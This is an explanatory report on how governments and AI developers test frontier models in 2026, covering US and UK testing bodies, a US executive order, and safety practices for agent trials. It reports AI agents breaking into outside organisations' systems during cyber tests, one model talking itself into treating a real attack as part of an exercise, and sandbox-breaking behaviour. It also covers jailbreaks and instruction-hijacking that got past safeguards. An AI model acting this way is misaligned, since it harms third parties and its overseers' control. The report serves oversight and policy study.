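The exclusion zone has to allow for how far a vehicle can travel before it stops. A boat at 35 knots covers about 18 metres a second. Suppose the operator takes three seconds to notice a problem, the abort command takes two seconds to work, and the boat then slows steadily to a halt over ten seconds. The boat travels about 180 metres in that time. If the radio link fails and the boat's software waits 30 seconds for a signal before it stops the engine, the distance is about 630 metres.

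The Navy's accidents show two weaknesses in this approach. A stationary boat is usually safe alone but becomes an obstacle when others are moving, so an abort may have to stop every vehicle in the trial. An exclusion zone can't protect the crews who launch, tow and recover the drones, so they need to be sure that a drone's engine can't start while they are beside it.

Aircraft are harder to make safe because they can't simply stop. The two pilots aboard the X-62A could take over from the AI, but an uncrewed aircraft needs a remote pilot, a safe route home that it can fly by itself, or a device that brings it down inside the exclusion zone.

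### Dangerous material in the tester's hands

Anthropic gives outside cyber evaluators and some early partners versions of its models with reduced safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An employee of one of these organisations, or a thief with an employee's password, could use such a model to attack someone, and the records might look much like those of an ordinary test.

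Tests of weapons knowledge can leave behind a file of hazardous answers. In the Amazon-led study, for example, volunteers wrote attack plans and experts graded them. Someone who stole the plans would have a mixture of good and bad ideas, and the grades would show them which plans the experts thought best. Testers could delete the plans after recording the grades, but nobody could then check the grading. Keeping the plans and grades in separate places, with different staff in charge of each, would reduce the danger without losing the evidence.

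Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), addresses this risk when developers give the US government access to a covered frontier model, meaning one whose cyber capability the NSA director finds to pass a classified threshold. The order makes that access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it.

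The order doesn't define "appropriate" and leaves the terms to a voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official described the framework as complete by early August. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose model leaked from an agency would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

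Holding less material also protects against harm. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research prototype and barred its researchers from using it.

### The American guidance of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The practices draw partly on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely, according to ExecutiveGov. They are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards.

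The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. If an outsider tricks the agent into an attack, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it doesn't count. The Hugging Face attack clearly fits the definition. Anthropic's incidents are less clear, because it had told Claude to break into a target and hadn't limited where Claude could look. But Anthropic plainly didn't want its models to attack real companies, so the incidents probably compromised an implicit limit.

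The practices fall into five phases, according to National Law Review: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Under them, an organisation assesses the risk before a test, watches for unexpected activity, and stops that activity while preserving the evidence. It then confirms that containment works before restarting, and informs the people affected.

Organisations must meet any existing legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. The agencies also ask them to voluntarily share further details with CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. This includes near misses, in which an agent could easily have caused an incident but didn't. Near misses are especially useful because they can expose a weakness before anyone is hurt.

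In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is written for AI developers and neglects the outsiders their agents attack. According to the article, OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The criticism is only partly fair, because the guidance does ask operators to notify the people affected. But compliance is voluntary, so victims can't count on being notified, and Hugging Face had to start defending itself without knowing that the attack came from a test.

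National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. If courts use them this way, ignoring these voluntary practices could become costly. NIST also plans to add AI to its main guidance on responding to security incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Realism or containment

Cutting a test off from the outside world makes it safer, but the test then reveals less about what a model could do in the real world. UK AISI had allowed its agents to go online because real attackers can search the web and download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

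After July, testers moved towards containment. UK AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to run cyber tests offline by default, and considers exceptions for unreleased models case by case. These changes are sensible, but they make new scores harder to compare with old ones. A model may do worse than its predecessor because only the predecessor had internet access.

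Testers could estimate the effect of isolation by running most attempts offline and a few online under close supervision. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 offline attempts and 14 of 20 online ones. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points, so the testers would know that isolation lowered the score but only roughly by how much.

If agents misbehaved as often as they did in UK AISI's test, even 20 online attempts would carry about an 82% chance of at least one unauthorised action. Agents may misbehave less often in a better-designed test, since UK AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks so that the agents saw no permitted way to solve them. Supervisors would still have to be able to stop an agent quickly. The Hugging Face attack averaged about 280 recorded events an hour, if it lasted the two and a half days that California alleges.

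A more realistic simulation also makes it easier for a model to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it wasn't. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet. The instruction still applies if the isolation fails. But a criminal wouldn't give a model that instruction, so it makes the test slightly less realistic.

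Field trials involve the same compromise. A drone boat that performs well in an empty exclusion zone may still fail to avoid fishing boats. If it stops whenever it loses its radio link, it is safer on the range, but an enemy could disable it by jamming the signal. Testers can add remotely controlled obstacles or try some of these situations in a simulator, then gradually make the live trials harder.

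Stopping tests altogether is also dangerous, because a model has the same abilities whether or not anyone measures them. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models until it had better protections. Such a pause does little harm if the developer also delays the release. Otherwise, the public will get the model before outside testers know what it can do.

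## How has the United States government tested frontier models?

The United States government began testing unreleased frontier models under agreements that a small civilian office signed in 2024. By the end of 2026, the NSA had taken the lead and the civilian office had stopped publishing its assessments. Officials had also restricted the newest models from two leading American developers, but they gave so few public reasons that it is hard to tell how much the tests influenced their decisions.

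### A civilian start

The U.S. government tested frontier models through the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In August 2024, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. The institute could tell a company about alarming findings, but it had no power to delay a release.

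Because a measurement agency has few experts on nuclear weapons or nerve agents, the institute set up a taskforce in November 2024 called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The security agencies were therefore involved almost from the beginning, although a civilian body led the work. Evaluators from across government can take part in the tests and give feedback through the taskforce, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

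In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI, and its mission now included comparing American models with foreign ones. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes making models follow human values, to AI security, which includes protecting models from cyberattacks.

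Despite its change of name, CAISI seems to have continued testing frontier models as it did under President Biden, according to two people familiar with its role cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### What CAISI published about DeepSeek

CAISI could publish most freely about foreign models whose weights anyone could download, since it needed no agreement with the developer. On September 30, 2025, it released an evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks.

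The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

CAISI also tested the models' safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In a separate test, CAISI gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow these instructions.

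These safeguard results are more useful to businesses than to a security service. A company that builds a product on DeepSeek's model needs to know how easily an outsider could hijack it. But the refusal rate matters much less to a skilled attacker, who can download the model and retrain it. CAISI's mission included supporting American industry, which gave readers a reason to check its choice of comparisons. They could check because CAISI named the models and described its methods.

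CAISI published another evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026. The following month, Senator Ted Budd argued that CAISI's research helped developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Five major developers had now agreed to government testing, and the new agreements allowed for tests in classified environments.

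CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, about two a month since the first agreements, and some were of advanced models that had not yet been released. The total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, because each could be anything from an afternoon of automated questions to weeks of red teaming.

Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found an error message in its place, and later a link to CAISI's home page. White House officials had ordered CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI, according to people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

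In April the White House forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

### What Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, after his officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory the testing should be. Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up a testing programme. They had to consult several White House officials and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so NIST had an advisory role in work that CAISI was already doing.

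Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials. In the Federal Register text, "determination" might refer only to setting the threshold, but DiMolfetta reports that the director also decides which models meet it.

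The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which allows the agencies to share very little. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies. But keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below it.

The clause covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

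Under clause (b), the agencies must design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who might include companies that run critical infrastructure.

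The 30 days are a maximum, and they end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on October 31 and to everyone else on November 30. The government could have the model from October 1, 60 days before the public. A developer could also comply with the clause by offering the government only five days.

Thirty days is long enough for a lot of automated testing, such as repeated attempts at UK AISI's Zero Energy network, but too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one by Hong and colleagues.

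The choice of partners also matters commercially. A bank that gets a powerful model early can repair its software before attackers have the same tool, while a rival outside the group has to wait. Ropes & Gray therefore expects that the framework could create tiered access.

Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than the ban on mandatory approval that news reports often describe. The clause prevents officials from using Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

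The framework is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns that it could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Ropes & Gray thinks a voluntary framework could become an expected standard once most developers join, because companies that stay out might face informal pressure. The table compares the new programme with CAISI's existing work.

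| | CAISI's testing | The Section 3 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A civilian centre in the Commerce Department | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA |
| Subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Models with public weights | Included, such as DeepSeek's | Excluded |
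| Publication | Some reports, until June 2026 | Classified benchmark and threshold |

### The halt to public assessments

Soon after the president signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI could still test models and share its findings within the government. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

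The halt covered all of CAISI's model assessments, not just the results that are too dangerous to publish. CAISI's DeepSeek report had already included useful scores without dangerous details.

Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser on June 26. He supported a role for the NSA but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". OpenAI also wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. The company had a practical interest in this because it already worked with CAISI, and security officials might be more inclined to delay its models.

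### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using two of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

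The US government helped to test Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic said that American officials, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, wrote on June 9 that his testers had needed only a few hours to make Fable 5 give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) found no clear evidence that this work had prompted the directive. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that a different jailbreak, reported by Amazon, had alarmed the Commerce Department.

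Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. From what officials had told it, the company understood that someone had bypassed the safeguards by asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

If that account is accurate, the jailbreak added little to what an attacker could already do. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government didn't publish evidence that would let anyone else judge. Officials might also have worried that a small gap in the safeguards of such a capable model would soon widen, as happened in UK AISI's testing.

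The restrictions lasted 18 days. On June 30 Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The next day, Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

CAISI's tests appear to have had little influence on either decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials afterwards. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

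DiMolfetta reports that parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of the directive. The agency has been using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

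A person familiar with the request said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. On this account, being about as capable as Mythos was enough to bring a closer review, even if the model hadn't failed a test.

OpenAI began the limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stage the release. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, OpenAI wrote more mildly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It also said it didn't want this process to become the long-term default.

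CAISI then did further testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later, 13 days after the limited launch.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. That may well be legally correct, because the government had made a request and OpenAI had agreed to it. But OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's models off the market, and could reasonably have feared similar treatment if it refused. According to one of Axios' sources, Lutnick had also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

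In both cases, testing gave officials information and time to negotiate, but it did not make the decision predictable. No published rule stated which score would cause a delay or what a developer had to do to end one.

### The secret framework and the NSA's demand for models

The order's deadline for producing such rules was August 1. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework, but didn't release it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, notes that the White House also withheld the testing metrics and the date when companies would start using the framework. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

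The three companies could therefore prepare in a way that a smaller developer without a copy could not. The White House also told major developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models. This is a significant gap because developers can't withdraw open-weight models after release.

Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that his agency wanted "access to all the models". He didn't name the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running it on government computers or receiving it for tests on classified networks. Kosiba's remarks also didn't show that the programme was fully operating.

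The NSA wants to use these models as well as test them. That gives it expertise in what they can do, but also a reason to want powerful hacking tools to exist.

Testing large models inside the intelligence agencies is expensive. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times report that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for the chips the spy agencies needed to run the latest models. Officials feared that a chip shortage was causing the agencies to fall behind in testing and using AI for top-secret work. The $9 billion is about 600 times CAISI's funding for 2026, but it covers much more than safety tests, so it doesn't show how much the Section 3 programme costs.

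That funding was about $15 million, according to Transformer. Congress provided the usual $10 million, and a federal technology fund lent CAISI another $10 million to spend over two years. CAISI is nonetheless known for having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. A broader draft bill would authorise $100 million. Legal status would make it harder for a president to sideline CAISI, but neither that status nor more funding would by itself oblige a company or another agency to act on its findings.

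### CAISSI in autumn 2026

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump turned first to the companies. In late September, the companies' leaders agreed to voluntary standards, including working with independent auditors to check that models behave as their designers intended.

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force reports directly to the president and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four leaders named in the announcement comes from the Commerce Department, where CAISSI (formerly CAISI) does its testing.

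By November CAISSI had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared this would let politics affect the findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money.

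CAISSI had still not resumed publishing its model assessments three months after the framework was completed, although officials had originally tied the halt to implementing the executive order.

CAISSI continued to publish other work. It helped write the October guidance on incidents during testing, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes, and worked with Scale AI on DualChem. The government was therefore still willing to explain publicly how to test a model, but kept its findings about particular models private.

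In spring 2026, Congress's auditors at GAO posed as ordinary users and, without telling the developers, tried to get four commercial models (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok) to help plan attacks. All four had safeguards that blocked the auditors at some point, for example by refusing a request or suspending the account, but the auditors got around them each time. Each model produced a plan in less than 12 hours, and experts GAO consulted judged the plans viable, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

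GAO published its conclusions in November without the prompts, the details of the plans or the names of the models that produced them. Covert testing is a useful check on the safeguards the public encounters, because developers can't prepare for a test they don't know about. But GAO ran only one test on each model, which is too few to compare the models. It also didn't compare the results with what someone could plan using only a search engine, so the tests don't measure uplift. GAO ran the tests after the models were released, when any harm might already have been done.

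### Requests to slow down

The NSA may have more influence over releases than the executive order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays their release. The administration has also "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

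The article doesn't name the models or explain what rejection involved, which could have been anything from a formal order to advice that a company chose to follow. If developers felt they had no real choice, the process had much the same effect as a licence, even though Section 3 created no power to require one.

One request concerned research rather than a release. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

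Such a pause would reduce what a thief could steal from the companies. It would also delay finding weaknesses that defenders need to fix, and it wouldn't stop a foreign laboratory from finding them independently. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. The NSA then warned the public sooner than the companies had expected to replace vulnerable encryption, and it issued guidelines for doing so.

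## How have Britain and other governments tested frontier models?

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and it still publishes results for named models. But most of those models belong to American companies, and in September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked two of these companies to let US agencies test their models first. EU law requires developers to test their own models. The tests in China's published rules mostly cover what chatbots say to the public.

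### How UK AISI works

UK AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no direct regulatory powers and can't demand a model or delay a release, so it tests by agreement with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such agreements with both institutes, under which the institutes look for weaknesses and OpenAI tries to fix them.

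Transformer reported in 2026 that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press put the funding ratio at about eight, mainly because it left out CAISI's temporary loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year, which fits the £66 million reported by the Greek news site Reporter.gr.

Most of that money probably pays for people's work. At the typical costs UK AISI reported, the 23 successful attacks on its Zero Energy network would have cost about $7,000 in total, whereas building the network took five months.

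UK AISI has close links with British intelligence. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, helped review the security design of Zero Energy. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the reviewers found no complete route to the target. That makes the models' success more impressive, although UK AISI's own checks had missed the router fault that made the attack easier.

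Based on the result, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to install security updates on exposed systems within hours rather than days. It could give this advice without publishing instructions for an attack. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027.

UK AISI set out its publication policy in a February 2024 statement on its approach to evaluations. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate a test. It publishes selected results but leaves out proprietary information and anything sensitive for national security. It also said that its evaluations are not certificates of safety.

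The amount of detail UK AISI publishes varies. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names the models and makes clear that their cyber safeguards were off. In a joint exercise with other countries, the institute identified the models only by letters. The policy lets UK AISI judge what is sensitive, and outsiders can't tell how much it has held back.

### What it found in GPT-5.6

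OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model's public release in July, describes several rounds of testing by UK AISI. In each round, the testers looked for ways around the safeguards, and OpenAI tried to block the ones they reported.

OpenAI gave the testers more information than an attacker would have. They could read the exact wording of its safety policy and the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer. They could also see immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same weaknesses, but might have months to look for them.

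UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some allowed the model to work through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, whereas some methods of getting past a filter make the model perform worse.

Before releasing the model, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks. UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones, but OpenAI was free to release the model anyway.

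OpenAI's own tests are consistent with UK AISI's warning. The company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an NVIDIA A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak worked 10.0% of the time at first, and never after OpenAI made changes. That is a good result against one attack, but UK AISI kept finding others. In another test, OpenAI's monitoring system caught only 80.6% of the difficult cyber examples, compared with 94.8% in biology.

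Testers could estimate how many jailbreaks remain by comparing what two teams find independently. If the teams find *a* and *b* jailbreaks, and *c* of these are the same, a rough estimate of the total is:

total = a × b / c

If two teams each find ten flaws and only two are the same, the estimated total is 50, of which the teams have found 18. The true number could well be higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws first. OpenAI could compare results this way, since four private organisations also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards.

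Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some and reported them privately. In 2025 it found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Combined with a trick to hijack the agent, they gave an attacker control of the session about half the time.

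### Who gets to test first

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official who said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted to secure American systems before letting partners have the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

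Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. According to Reporter.gr, the company was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI declined to comment on the request. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the American agencies had finished with that model in time, or OpenAI had shared it before the request took effect.

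The order of testing matters because there is little time before a release. If a developer has a model ready 40 days before its planned release, and American agencies have exclusive access for 30 days, the maximum under Executive Order 14409, UK AISI would have ten days. That is enough for many automated tests, but perhaps not for several rounds of finding and fixing jailbreaks.

The American case is strongest for a model that can find unknown flaws in government software, because a head start would give officials time to fix them. It is weaker for tests of safeguards, because a jailbreak that UK AISI doesn't get the chance to report could also be used against Americans.

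The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. It is unclear from that account whether American agencies still test each model first. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that UK AISI would keep its access. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

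Both companies have since given UK AISI unreleased models. It tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13. The twelve attempts took about 15 hours each, so the testers must have run several at once to finish in four days.

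### Joint tests by several governments

UK AISI also works with other countries' testing bodies through an international network, which held its first joint exercise in November 2024 and its second in February 2025. The third, held later that year, tested AI agents and had two parts. UK AISI lists participants from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not from the United States.

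| | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Material | About 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools, in nine languages | Two public hacking benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode |
| Other participants | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | Australia, Canada, EU AI Office, Kenya, South Korea |
| Main question about method | Can AI graders replace people? | Which settings change the score? |

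In the first part, agents behaved safely much less often than chatbots had in an earlier exercise. One model passed about 57% of tests in its best language and the other 35%, whereas pass rates in the earlier exercise had reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and subjects, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model that is safe in conversation may not be safe when it acts as an agent.

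The organisers were more interested in the methods than in the scores. The earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly change a result, but the evidence from the third was more mixed. In its cyber tests, the participants varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Removing a tool or changing the instructions made no significant difference to either model.

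Two governments could therefore test the same model at different temperatures and disagree about how dangerous it is. They can't rule this out by showing that temperature didn't affect some other model. Some settings that seemed harmless may also have had effects the exercise was too small to detect.

One reason is that repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If testers make *m* attempts at each task, and results on the same task have a correlation of *r*, then *n* attempts in total are worth only about this many independent ones:

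n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten attempts at each of 40 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the 400 attempts provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. The participants used a statistical model that accounts for this grouping. Otherwise, they could easily have mistaken chance differences for real ones.

Singapore's AISI later published a longer account of both parts, *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”*. The institute hopes the work will lead to a common approach to safety testing in many languages.

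### Why allies find it hard to share sensitive tests

The network could share this exercise widely because the cyber tests used public benchmarks and the report didn't name the models. Test questions about weapons are much harder to share. Intelligence services normally share material on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. If British experts used American intelligence to write a question, they would need American consent before showing it to Singapore.

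The network's members also have very different intelligence relationships. Of the participants listed in the third exercise, only Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes New Zealand and the United States. American law restricts the sharing of nuclear weapon design information even more tightly, and Britain receives it under a special agreement from 1958. Even close allies may not want each other to see tests based on their own government's computer networks, because the tests could reveal weaknesses in those networks.

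Each extra copy also adds to the risk of theft. If nine governments hold the questions and each has an independent 5% chance of losing them to a spy in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

Governments can instead keep their questions secret and exchange only scores, but then they may struggle to explain a disagreement. Suppose Britain's test gives a model 60% and Australia's gives it 40%. The questions may differ in difficulty, or one country may have used better settings. To help find out why, both could run the same public benchmark. If their scores differ on that too, the settings are probably part of the reason.

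The double-blind method that UK AISI and Singapore's institute have helped pilot might eventually let one government use another's test questions without reading them, but allies would still have to agree on whose hardware to trust.

### The European Union's legal duties

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It makes testing compulsory for the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including documented red teaming, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

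The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

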